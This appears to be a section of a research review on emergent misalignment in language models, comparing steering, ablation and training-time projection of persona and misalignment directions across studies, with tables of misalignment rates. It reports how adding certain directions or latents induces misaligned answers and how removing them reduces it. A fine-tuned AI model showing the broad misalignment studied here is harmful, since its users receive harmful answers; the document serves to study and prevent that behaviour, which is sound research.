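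The rate then collapses at 0.50, so the curve forms an inverted U. As the previous section explained, the rate falls because the model becomes incoherent, not because it behaves well again. Drake and Eberstadt also found that misalignment rose over a limited range of strengths and that coherence dropped sharply beyond it.

This is probably the cleanest of the induction results, since Nadaf fixed both the direction and the range of doses in advance. However, Nadaf drew only one random subspace, so the flat line may not hold for random vectors in general. The persona subspace also overlaps considerably (average cosine 0.565) with the direction that Lu and colleagues identified as separating the default assistant from other roles, so steering might work partly by pushing the model out of its assistant role. Removing this overlap made no difference in Nadaf's experiment on preventing misalignment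 during training, but Nadaf did not repeat the check for steering.

### Moving a direction between models

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a direction computed from a fine-tuned model's answers also works in a model that has only pretraining in common with the first. They took a direction from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B that they had fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to the base model, which has had only pretraining. They also took a direction from a base model fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to an instruction-tuned model fine-tuned on secure code.

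With the direction added, the raw base model gave 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000, compared with 18 with a random vector and 11 without steering. The secure-code model gave 67 out of 2,000, compared with 1 with a random vector and 3 without steering. The misaligned answers came from all eight questions. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment with directions from three more training runs, the average misalignment rate was 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random vectors. They left out a fourth run because only one of its 251 coherent answers was misaligned, too few to compute a direction from. The 2.83% therefore applies only to runs in which the fine-tuning had worked.

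These directions came from answers to the same eight questions that Drake and Eberstadt used for testing, so they also tried twenty new ones. On the new questions, the steered base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% with a random vector and 3.8% without steering. The base model has had no training as an assistant and gives some bad answers even without steering, but steering raised the rate by a similar amount on both sets of questions, around 2.5 to 3 percentage points.

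That gain is far smaller than Nadaf's 45.4% or Vetter and colleagues' 62%, but insecure code also has little effect on this model. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the base model on it with LoRA, the misalignment rate over four runs was only 1.84%, so the transplanted direction produces at least as much misalignment as the training it came from.

Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave misalignment rates of about 22%, but a direction from the medical model had only a modest effect on the raw base model, clearly different from the controls only at the highest strength. Drake and Eberstadt also built directions from the text of the medical, financial and sports training data, without using any fine-tuned model. Those directions produced misalignment rates of about 2%, against 0.75 to 1% for random vectors, and failed the statistical test set in advance. So neither a very misaligned source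 model nor very harmful training text guarantees a direction that works elsewhere.

### From "can cause" to "did cause"

An ordinary model can give evil answers when its system prompt tells it to be evil. The prompt is then sufficient for the misbehavior, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning on bad medical advice works the same way. Steering with a persona vector is closely related to prompting, since the vector is the average effect of such prompts on the model's activations. To build an "evil" vector for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt sampled 1,000 answers under evil system prompts and kept the 479 that were evil and coherent enough.

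Any model that will play a villain on request must have some internal state that leads to villainous answers. A successful steering experiment shows that researchers have found a direction that leads to such a state. Fine-tuning might produce similar answers through that direction or in another way.

In some of Vetter and colleagues' data, the second possibility looks more likely. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a latent they call "Lethal Force Advocacy" produced misaligned answers 12.5% of the time. But the model trained on bad security advice gave misaligned answers 27.1% of the time even though this latent was less active in it than in the control fine-tune. In the model trained on bad medical advice, the latent's activity had risen, but more than 4,000 other latents had risen further. This latent can cause misalignment, but a rise in its activity did not cause the security model's misalignment.

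#### The size of the push

In terms of the mediation formulas, a test of what fine-tuning did would set the activation along the direction to the value that it has after fine-tuning. The right amount to add is

$$\delta = E[h_F \cdot \hat v] - E[h_P \cdot \hat v],$$

the difference between the fine-tuned model's average position along the direction and the parent's. None of these experiments set the strength that way. They chose it from a range, usually by looking at coherence or at the misalignment rate itself.

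The induction ratio depends heavily on the dose. In Nadaf's results, it is about 1% at a dose of 0.15, 20% at 0.20, 71% at 0.25 and 164% at 0.30. The answers stayed coherent at all four doses, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one ratio over another, and reporting only the best dose gives only the highest ratio.

Matching the fine-tuned model also takes a large push, about 27% of the typical activation length at each of three layers. Before the experiment, Nadaf checked that ordinary activations extend at least 5% of their typical length along at least one direction in the persona subspace. If fine-tuning moves activations by much less than 27%, the steered model is in a state that the fine-tuned model never reaches, and similar answers from the two would be weak evidence of a shared cause.

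Drake and Eberstadt measured how far fine-tuning moves activations. Across five training runs, LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code shifted the instruction-tuned model's activations by an average of 7.9 units along the misalignment direction, compared with 0.4 for secure code. This fits the idea that the direction matters. But nearly all of the total shift lay along other directions. Steering is a very different kind of change because it puts the whole shift along one direction.

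Even the sign of the shift that fine-tuning produces depends on the text. The shift of 7.9 units was measured on the same answers used to compute the direction. On 200 ordinary answers to other questions, the same kind of fine-tuning moved the model slightly *away* from the direction, with a cosine of −0.04, although fine-tuning on secure code moved it even further away. Adding a constant vector toward misalignment at every token is therefore at best a rough imitation of fine-tuning.

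#### Choosing latents by their effect

Wang and colleagues ranked, selected and tested their ten latents on the same 44 prompts. Picking the best of 1,000 noisy results exaggerates their effects, because some of them scored high by chance.

However, luck cannot account for much of this result. With 240 answers, a measured rate of 62% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the answers are independent, and somewhat more if they cluster by question. Choosing the best latent and strength could add several points, but it could not raise a latent with no effect to 62%. Unsteered models almost never give misaligned answers, and Vetter and colleagues' results with random latents show that trying 50 latents at several strengths does not produce many misaligned answers by chance. Wang and colleagues also saw misaligned behavior on a broader set of prompts when they steered with the selected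 latents. Three of the four Llama latents that worked for Vetter and colleagues were already on a list that Arditi and Chen had compiled with a different selection method and published in 2025.

The bigger problem is that the search does not show which directions, if any, a given fine-tuned model relies on. If someone tries 1,000 directions and ten produce misalignment, the model contains at least ten such directions, and probably many more, since each mixture of the ten is also a direction. The ten cannot all be the same mechanism, because different latents produce different kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues' first step helps by keeping only latents whose activity rose in the misaligned models, but Vetter and colleagues' random latents had passed the same kind of filter, and almost all of them did nothing.

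### A direction that the parent model ignores

The most awkward result for the induction ratio comes from Drake and Eberstadt. Besides the direction taken from models fine-tuned on insecure code, they built the "evil" vector described above, following Anthropic's persona vector method. No fine-tuned model and none of the standard test questions went into it. The two directions have something in common, with cosines between 0.35 and 0.55 depending on the training run. Drake and Eberstadt added both to three versions of Qwen2.5-32B:

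| Recipient | Code-derived direction | Independent persona vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | 3.55% | 3.88% | about 0.9% |
| Instruction-tuned model after secure-code training | 3.35% | 1.12% | 0 to 0.05% |
| Instruction-tuned parent | 0% | 11.50% | 0% |

In the instruction-tuned parent, the code-derived direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800, and one out of 800 on the twenty new questions. The added vector was exactly as long as the persona vector that produced 11.5% misaligned answers. When Drake and Eberstadt made it 1.5 times as long, only 38% of answers stayed coherent and the misalignment rate was still only 1%, so the low rate was not simply the result of adding too short a vector.

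Fine-tuning this parent on insecure code with LoRA gives an average misalignment rate of 3.41%. The induction ratio is therefore 0% for the direction that came from the misaligned model and about 337% for the one built without any misaligned model. If the ratio measured how much of the effect of fine-tuning acts through a direction, the direction from the misaligned model should have the higher ratio. The persona vector's advantage also depends on the questions. On the twenty new ones, it produced a misalignment rate of 2.88%, a quarter of its rate on the standard eight.

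Drake and Eberstadt suggest, but have not tested, that the code-derived direction contains components specific to the fine-tuned model that do not represent misalignment in the parent. The persona vector comes from the parent, so it has no such mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but the raw base model responds to the code-derived direction even though it is no closer to the fine-tuned model than the parent is.

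Another possibility is that misalignment in this model needs two changes at once. The secure-code model started from the same parent and stayed almost perfectly aligned, yet adding a code-derived direction raised its misalignment rate to 3.35%, almost exactly the rate that training on insecure code produces. Perhaps training on any code weakens something in the parent that would otherwise block the direction's effect. Steering the parent would then supply only one of the two changes, so the induction ratio would be zero in the parent and close to 100% in the secure-code model, even if the direction were essential to the misalignment.

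There is evidence against this explanation too. Drake and Eberstadt also tried the direction in a model with every weight trained on insecure code. That model had moved about twice as far back toward the raw base model as the secure-code model had, so whatever blocks the direction in the parent should have been even weaker in it. Yet the model gave misaligned answers at most 0.25% of the time at any strength. The comparison between the parent and the secure-code model is also confounded, because the secure-code model received a direction from the fine-tuned base model. Adding the same direction to all of these models, at a strength taken from the natural shift, would help separate the explanations.

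## Necessity: removing a direction from a misaligned model

Ablation deletes a direction from a misaligned model. If the bad answers then disappear, and deleting other directions does not have the same effect, the model depended on that direction to produce them. Steering cannot show how a misaligned model produces its bad answers, because it acts on a model that was aligned to begin with. Three studies have tested ablation on Qwen models while they generated text, and the misalignment rate fell by 36%, 54% and 99%. Much of the difference probably comes from where the researchers got the direction and how many layers they deleted it from.

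### Projection and the choice of layers

Ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

The formula subtracts the activation's component along $\hat v$, leaving that component at zero. An activation that extends 10 units along the direction loses 10, and one at −3 gains 3. For a subspace, the formula becomes $h \leftarrow h - VV^\top h$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Researchers don't have to choose how strongly to ablate, and a second ablation at the same point changes nothing.

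They do have to choose the layers. Suppose they ablate only at layer $\ell$. The next layer reads the cleaned activation and adds its own output $u$, so that

$$h_{\ell+1} \cdot \hat v = 0 + u \cdot \hat v.$$

Any part of $u$ that lies along $\hat v$ restores the removed component. This can easily happen, since the rest of the activation may still hold the information that led the model to write along $\hat v$. The usual remedy is to ablate at every layer, so that no layer receives an input with a component along $\hat v$.

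Ablating a direction at every layer can remove many more misaligned answers than ablating it at one layer. Nadaf summarises an experiment from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Anna Soligo and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. They computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 24. Ablating it at that layer alone reduced the rate to 4%, and ablating it at every layer reduced the rate to 0.25%.

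That comparison does not isolate the effect of later layers, because ablating everywhere also covers the layers before layer 24. But another of Soligo and colleagues' results suggests that the model's original layers write the component. They had fine-tuned the model with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can write along only one direction. That direction was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction (cosine 0.04), and deleting the misalignment direction from the adapter's output lowered the rate only from 17% to 13%. Most of the component therefore seems to come from the original layers, in response to something else that the adapter writes.

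Ablating a direction at every layer also deletes whatever else the model uses it for. A vector that separates misaligned from aligned answers at layer 24 may do something quite different at layer 5, so ablating it there may break something unrelated. Ablating at fewer layers reduces that risk but may leave some of the component in place.

### What ablation has removed

The table shows each reduction relative to the rate before ablation, without subtracting the rate for a control fine-tune. The studies used different questions and judges, so only rows for the same model are directly comparable.

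| Misaligned model | What the researchers deleted | Layers | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, rank-1 LoRA | Its own direction | Every layer | 17% | 0.25% | 99% |
| Qwen 14B, rank-1 LoRA | Its own direction | Layer 24 | 17% | 4% | 76% |
| Qwen 14B, LoRA | Persona subspace from the parent | 18, 24 and 30 | about 28% | about 18% | 36% |
| Qwen 32B, full fine-tuning | Its own direction | Most effective band | 21.4% | 9.8% | 54% |
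| Qwen 32B, full fine-tuning | Its own direction | Every layer | 21.4% | 3.1% | 86% |
| Qwen 32B, full fine-tuning | Independent persona vector | Last layer | 21.0% | 27.3% | −30% |
| Qwen 32B, full fine-tuning | Independent persona vector | Every layer | 21.0% | 7.6% | 64% |

Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. The model's own direction is the difference between its misaligned and aligned answers. Deleting that direction in one band of layers roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers without making the answers less coherent, while deleting a random direction left the rate near 22%. Picking the most effective band could have exaggerated the drop, but when they ran the ablation again, the rate fell from 21.0% to 10.1%, so luck in the sampled answers explains little of it. They have not repeated the ablation on a model trained with another seed.

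For this model, 54% is probably an underestimate, since the direction can return outside the band. The 86% from ablating at every layer is probably an overestimate, since the model also lost coherence. The evidence supports the claim that at least half of the model's misaligned answers depend on the direction, but it doesn't show whether the true share is closer to half or to nearly all.

Nadaf's result is the smallest of the three, but it is the most informative about what existed before the fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues, like Drake and Eberstadt, took their directions from models that were already misaligned. A large drop after deleting such a direction shows that the misbehavior depends on it, but not that the direction represents a persona or existed before the fine-tuning. Nadaf fixed the subspace in the parent model beforehand, so the 36% reduction is evidence that something already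 in the parent carries part of the misalignment. The interval is wide, 16.6% to 51.9%, but it excludes both zero and a near-total reduction.

Nadaf started from the same parent model as Soligo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so model size cannot explain the gap between 36% and 99%. Nadaf ablated at only three layers, the last being layer 30 of 48, so the 18 layers after it could add the component back. The parent's subspace may also miss part of what the fine-tuned model uses. Ablating that subspace and Soligo and colleagues' direction in one model at the same layers would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this.

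### A persona vector that is sufficient but not necessary

The bottom two rows of the table concern the "evil" vector that Drake and Eberstadt built from prompts in the instruction-tuned parent. Adding it to that parent had produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, the highest rate they induced in their study. Before running the ablation, they predicted in writing that deleting the vector would reduce the medical model's misalignment.

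The misalignment rate rose from 21.0% to 27.3% after the ablation, whereas deleting the model's own direction lowered it to 10.1%. The 6.3-point increase is about three times its standard error if the 800 answers in each condition are independent, but they come from only eight questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, there is no sign that the ablation reduced misalignment.

Ablating the vector at every layer gave a lower rate of misaligned answers, 7.6%, but only because many answers stopped making sense. Only 26% were still coherent prose, and about 29% of those were misaligned. The corresponding figure was 29.5% in another set of answers from the same model with no intervention.

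So this vector can cause misalignment, but there is no evidence that the medical model's misalignment depends on it. One explanation is that fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused the misbehavior through a different mechanism. This is geometrically possible if the persona vector's cosine with the medical direction is about 0.45, in the range found for the directions from insecure code, because deleting the persona vector would then leave 80% of the medical direction's squared length.

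The other explanation is that the persona vector was ablated in the wrong place. Drake and Eberstadt ablated it at the last layer, where an ablation can change only how the final activation is turned into a choice of token. By then, the earlier layers have already run with the component in place. Ablating it at every layer would avoid this problem, but doing so made the model incoherent, so Drake and Eberstadt make no claim about whether the vector is necessary. A fairer test would ablate it in the same band of middle or late layers where ablating the model's own direction worked, and check that the answers stay coherent.

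The medical model's own direction shows roughly the opposite pattern. Deleting it removes half of the misalignment, but adding it to the raw base model has only a modest effect. The two vectors show that a high induction ratio can't replace an ablation test, and that a direction whose removal reduces misalignment in one model won't necessarily induce it strongly in another.

Nadaf's subspace passed both tests, but using it to induce misalignment in the parent worked far better than deleting it to remove misalignment from the fine-tuned model. A behavior unrelated to emergent misalignment shows a similar gap. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, adding a direction to Llama 3.3 70B raised the frequency of one type of response from 0% to 86%, while ablating the direction cut the response's natural frequency by somewhat more than half.

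### Why negative steering is a different test

Many studies reduce misalignment by subtracting a fixed multiple of a direction,

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \hat v,$$

which looks much like ablation. The difference is that every activation now moves by the same amount, however far it extended along the direction. Suppose that activations in the parent extend 2 units along $\hat v$ on average and that fine-tuning has raised the average to 10. Subtracting 8 restores the average, but an activation that was at 3 ends up at −5. Subtracting 20 puts the average at −10, far on the other side of where the parent ever was.

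A model in that state has lost whatever fine-tuning added along the direction, and has also been pushed the opposite way. A strong enough push away from misalignment might improve the model's answers even if the direction had nothing to do with why they were bad, so an improvement doesn't show that the direction caused the misalignment.

The problem is worse for SAE latents because a latent is inactive on most tokens. On those tokens there is nothing to remove, so subtracting pushes the activation below zero. Both teams that steer with latents subtract at every token.

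Wang and colleagues found that subtracting each of their ten selected latents suppresses misalignment in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, and that the latents work across several misaligned models. As with positive steering, they used the highest steering strength that kept incoherence to 10% or less. This is good evidence that the latents can counteract the behavior. How much of the behavior depends on each latent remains unknown, because they didn't match the steering strength to the change that fine-tuning had made.

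#### Suppression latent by latent

Vetter and colleagues give the numbers for each latent. For every misaligned model they tried several strengths and report the lowest misalignment rate they reached, usually with at most 10% incoherent answers. Where the model was already less coherent than that, they looked for a rate close to its original incoherence. A selection of their results:

| Model and latent | Rate when added to an aligned model | Medical model | Legal model | Security model |
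|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B, no steering** | – | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Informal Expressive Register | 11.7% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| AI Colonization Briefing | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| **Gemma 2 9B, no steering** | – | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Megalomaniacal Declarations | 35.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35.0% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 9.6% |
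| **Qwen2.5 7B, no steering** | – | 25.4% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 4.2% | 17.9% | 14.6% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that how strongly a latent induces misalignment does not predict how well subtracting it suppresses misalignment. In Gemma 3, for example, "AI Colonization Briefing" was the weakest of the nine latents that induced misalignment, yet subtracting it worked about as well as subtracting the jailbreak persona, and much better in the legal model. In Qwen, subtracting the strongest inducer nearly eliminated misalignment in the medical model but barely reduced it in the legal one.

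Their other example, Gemma 2, is less convincing. They treat "Prescriptive Gender Morality", which suppresses misalignment poorly, as its strongest inducer, but their detailed results give "Megalomaniacal Declarations" a slightly higher induction rate, and that latent is also by far the best suppressor. In all three misaligned Llama models, too, the strongest inducer was the best suppressor. The ability to induce misalignment and the ability to suppress it seem to go together in some models and not in others.

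Some of these results show that negative steering does not test necessity. In Gemma 3's security model, the latent "Informal Expressive Register" was less active than in the control fine-tune, so an increase in its activity cannot have caused that model's misalignment. Subtracting it still cut the misalignment rate from 27.1% to 11.3%.

Adding helpful latents reduces misalignment just as well as subtracting harmful ones. In Gemma 2's medical model, increasing a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. In Llama's, increasing a latent for the assistant describing its own role lowered it from 22.9% to 1.7%. These latents had become less active during the harmful fine-tuning, so the steering may partly restore what the model lost. But several different interventions can probably each move a model back toward ordinary assistant behavior, so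 the Gemma result probably doesn't mean that a shortage of polite uncertainty accounts for 95% of the model's misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues' comparison with random latents covers only induction. Without a similar comparison for suppression, it's hard to know how many of the models' latents would reduce misalignment if pushed hard enough. Subtracting a latent does not always help. Subtracting "Deceptive Entrapment Tactics", for example, left Gemma 2's medical model at 28.3%, slightly above where it started.

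### Steering toward honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried to correct a misaligned model with a direction for honesty. They found the direction in the original Llama 3.3 70B by comparing its activations under two system prompts, one telling it to admit a mistake and the other telling it to deflect. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%.

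One of their methods moves an activation to a chosen position $s$ along the direction,

$$h \leftarrow h + (s - h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

but only if the activation lies on the dishonest side of a boundary. With $s = 0$ and no boundary, this is exactly ablation. With $s$ equal to the parent's average position, it would be close to the ideal test from causal mediation, which asks what the fine-tuned model would do if its activation along the direction were the same as before fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted a practical defense, so they set $s$ far into honest territory, 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest answers. Their second method reflects activations across the boundary and, at the strength they used, leaves each one seven times as far beyond it as it had been short of it.

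The two methods lowered the misalignment rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, reductions of 41% and 49%. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the model scored 56.3% for honesty before the harmful fine-tuning and 46.2% after it. Steering raised the misaligned model's score to 79.4% and 74.6%. About half of the misalignment remained even though the steered model was more honest than before the fine-tuning, so dishonesty along this direction can't account for all of the misalignment.

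The reductions show that a direction from the original model still works after the fine-tuning, which is useful to a developer who has a trusted earlier version of a model. Because the steering went far past neutral, dishonesty doesn't necessarily account for 41% to 49% of the misalignment.

### Does ablation simply damage the model?

One objection to all of these experiments is that deleting part of a model's activations might disrupt the model in general. Misaligned answers are a minority of these models' output, so a disrupted model might just fall back on bland, safe replies. In that case, a drop in misalignment would be weak evidence about the particular direction removed.

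The standard control is to delete a random direction instead. This left the rate unchanged in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment and raised it by 1.6% of its starting value in Nadaf's. But the control is weaker for ablation than for steering, because matching the lengths of the vectors doesn't affect how much is deleted. Only about 1.4% of an activation's length typically lies along a random direction, so deleting that component would be unlikely to change any model's behavior.

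Deleting other meaningful directions is a harder test, and Drake and Eberstadt's results hold up fairly well against it. Ablating a direction taken from models trained on insecure code did not remove the medical model's misalignment, and ablating the persona vector in the last layer was followed by more misalignment. So deleting a meaningful direction does not by itself make a model safer. However, neither comparison controls for how much activation was deleted, and the persona vector was ablated at a different layer.

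Stable coherence is also evidence against general damage, but coherence scores, which measure only whether answers make sense, can miss a lot of it. Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty steering on the original Llama model with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Their first method lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%, and the second only to 78.9%. Yet the two methods had nearly the same coherence scores in the main honesty tests, 87 and 89 out of 100.

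In the same comparison, the method that did less damage to the model's knowledge also removed slightly more of the misalignment. If damage were the cause of the reduction, the more damaging method should have removed more, so this result is some evidence against that explanation. For ablation itself, the most useful additions would be a similar knowledge exam on the ablated model and a control direction that accounts for as much of the activation as the direction being tested.

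## Removing a direction while the model is being trained

Removing a direction from a finished model shows whether the model needs it to give misaligned answers. Removing the direction during fine-tuning and restoring it before testing shows whether misalignment needs the direction to form. The results can differ, because fine-tuning might depend on the direction early on and then spread the behavior to other parts of the network, so that removing it later has little effect. Or a model fine-tuned without the direction might learn the same behavior another way, even though an ordinary fine-tuned model depends on the direction.

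Nadaf found that deleting the persona subspace from a finished model removed 36% of its misalignment, while deleting it at the same three layers throughout training left no misaligned answers. However, the model trained this way also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### Projection on every forward pass

Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, mainly on risky financial advice. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts the training text, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights to reduce the error. On every forward pass, Nadaf deleted the previously saved persona subspace from the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30, using the same projection as in run-time ablation. In the backward pass, this projection also acts on the training signal at those three points. Later layers can still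 write along the subspace, as they can in run-time ablation, so the restriction is only partial.

Nadaf switched the projection off before generating any test answers, so the results reflect the trained weights alone.

| What Nadaf changed during training | Misalignment rate | Adherence to the narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Deleted the persona subspace from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
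| Deleted a random subspace from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Trained only two kinds of matrix | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Same, without gradient along the persona subspace | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Same, with only gradient along the persona subspace | 11.5% | 50.7% |

The zero misalignment rate covers 2,100 answers from three training runs with different random seeds. The ordinary fine-tune gave misaligned answers to 58 of the 83 prompts, while the model trained under projection gave none. Its answers were more coherent, averaging 96 out of 100 compared with 86. Nadaf also found no misalignment a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through training, and almost none (0.024%) after a second pass through the data. When the training data was extreme-sports advice instead of financial advice, projection reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 25.9% to zero.

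The random control has the same weakness as in the run-time experiment, since a random subspace holds very little of a typical activation.

### The same projection on the weight gradient

Nadaf also tried to keep the *weights* from changing along the subspace. In LoRA's add-on $BA$, the matrix $B$ determines what the add-on can write. Nadaf trained add-ons only for the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream, and filtered the gradient of $B$, which sets the direction of each weight update:

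$$\nabla B \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,\nabla B.$$

Here the columns of $U$ span the persona directions from all three layers, up to 12 in total. The filter had no visible effect. The misalignment rate was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it, and the model learned the narrow task equally well either way.

This null result is further evidence that weight updates can shift activations along a direction without pointing along it, as Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 adapter seems to have done. Developers therefore can't rely on filtering weight updates to keep a model's activations away from a direction.

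The reverse filter, $\nabla B \leftarrow UU^\top \nabla B$, kept only the part of the gradient along the subspace. The resulting model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, but it learned the narrow task much less well. So updates along the subspace can cause some misalignment, but they aren't necessary for it. Nadaf didn't run the same test with 12 random directions, which might produce as much misalignment as the persona directions.

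The activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrix and the gradient experiment only two, so the experiments differ in more than where the projection acts. But their unfiltered models had similar misalignment rates, so the difference in matrices probably doesn't explain the contrast between 0.0% and 26.6%.

### The model may not have learned the lesson

Before the experiment, Nadaf decided to call the projection a targeted intervention only if adherence to the narrow task stayed within 5 percentage points of the ordinary fine-tune's. Adherence fell by 90.2 points, to zero.

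The model trained under projection gave no misaligned answers and no reckless financial advice, but neither would a model that had learned nothing from the financial data. Its average alignment score was about 93, close to the 95 that the parent model scored with a weak random vector added, so it is hard to distinguish from a model that was never fine-tuned by these measures. Its misalignment rate of zero may therefore show only that this dataset is hard to learn without the persona subspace. This is a weaker claim than that the model generalizes from bad financial advice to broad misalignment through that subspace.

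Nadaf does not count the loss of the narrow task as independent evidence, for instance that the model can't give bad advice without the subspace, because both measures come from the same alignment score. An answer to an unrelated question counts as misaligned if it scores below 30, and the narrow measure applies a threshold of 50 to questions about finance. Anything that raises alignment scores on all questions will drive both measures to zero.

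For the same reason, Nadaf discounts the finding that a model trained on harmless data under the same projection still did its narrow task on 100% of scored answers. A high alignment score counts as success for that model, so the result was almost guaranteed. The models with a random projection or a filtered gradient also kept their narrow task, but they stayed misaligned. None of Nadaf's models lost most of its broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behavior.

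The collapse may have occurred because reckless financial advice is itself an instance of the broad disposition, in which case no intervention on a shared structure could remove one without the other. Or the projection may have damaged the model's ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf did not test that ability in this model, but tested it after a different intervention, which kept training from changing certain weights associated with misalignment. The model's score for portraying a competent bad adviser on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, whereas with an equally large random restriction it was 9.56.

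A third possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice only when the subspace is deleted, as it was during training, and so stopped when Nadaf restored the subspace. The random control can't rule this out, because a random projection hardly alters the activations. Testing the model with the projection still on could rule it out.

### Keeping the narrow task

Other experiments have reduced broad misalignment during training with less damage to the narrow task. Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA to fine-tune the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, deleting a misalignment direction in a band of late layers on every forward pass. They too restored the direction before testing. Across three seeds, the misalignment rate averaged 1.2%, compared with 5.1% after ordinary training and 5.0% when they deleted a random direction. Deleting the misalignment direction reduced the excess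 misalignment over models trained on secure code by about 79%.

They measured the narrow task by checking the security of the code, which avoids the overlap in Nadaf's measures. With the misalignment direction deleted, the model wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code samples, against 10.4% with a random direction deleted. Deleting the misalignment direction therefore reduced insecure code little more than deleting a random one did. But they also report 27.8% for ordinary training, apparently from a separate evaluation, so it is unclear whether both ablated models kept the skill or both lost much of it.

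Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They compare a base model with a misaligned one that has finished training and look for candidate directions, using either an SAE or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. People then interpret the candidates and choose which to delete during a new round of training. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Nadaf cautions that no single experiment produced the rounded tenfold figure and that the results vary severalfold with the model and the method used to find directions.

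Whether the model still learns the narrow task depends heavily on which directions are deleted. Nadaf reports that when Casademunt and colleagues skipped the interpretation step and deleted the leading principal components, the misalignment disappeared, but the model also failed to learn the intended task. Deleting directions that the model needs for learning in general is thus an easy way to get a large reduction in misalignment, and Nadaf's own result may have come about this way.

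Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide the best evidence that the broad and narrow behaviors can come apart. They selected a small set of SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B that induce misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from a misaligned one. During a fresh fine-tuning, they penalised the model for making these latents more active than in the original. For a latent with activity $z$, the penalty is

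$$\lambda\,\max(0,\; z_{\text{fine-tuned}} - z_{\text{original}})^2,$$

with the sign reversed for latents that misalignment makes less active. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction, so the model remains free to use the latent as much as it did before. This is closer to the ideal mediation test than deletion is, since it holds the latents near their values without harmful fine-tuning.

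Across six kinds of harmful data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average. The models' adherence to the narrow task, which was to give bad advice, fell by only about 4% in relative terms. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the latents on one set of prompts and tested on another, so they did not select latents just because they suited the test prompts. Their measurement of the narrow task is less precise because it used 30 to 100 held-out prompts per dataset.

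With longer training, the misalignment came back, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers. In their setting, misalignment usually forms through the chosen latents, but it can form without them if training continues long enough. Nadaf's projection still worked after a second pass, perhaps because a hard deletion is more difficult to bypass than a penalty or because the model was not learning the bad advice at all.

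### Steering away makes misalignment worse

If deleting a direction during training prevents misalignment, pushing activations the opposite way might seem likely to work even better. Drake and Eberstadt tried this with full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. At three layers, they subtracted a multiple of the medical misalignment direction throughout training, then removed the push before testing. Its length was four times the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers. They used three training seeds for each model size:

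| Model | Ordinary training | Steered away from the direction | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Misalignment rose in every seed at both sizes. The rates are shares of all answers, so a loss of coherence cannot have inflated them. Random pushes of the same length lowered misalignment, so not every strong disturbance during training makes a model more misaligned.

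Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that while they push the activations away from the direction, training changes the weights to push them back. When they stop, the changed weights still push the activations toward the direction.

### Why the operations differ in sign

Anthropic's preventative steering does the opposite of this experiment. Researchers *add* a persona vector such as "evil" while training the model on harmful data, and stop adding it afterwards. According to Anthropic, the model doesn't have to learn the shift in personality that would help it fit the data, because the vector already supplies it. The finished model behaves better than one trained without the vector.

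As a simplified example of how the signs arise, suppose the parent's activations are 0 along the direction and the model fits the harmful data best when later layers receive a value of 10.

| Intervention during training | Value the weights learn to supply | Value later layers receive in training | Value after the intervention ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Add 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
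| Subtract 6 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Project out | about 0 | 0 | about 0 |

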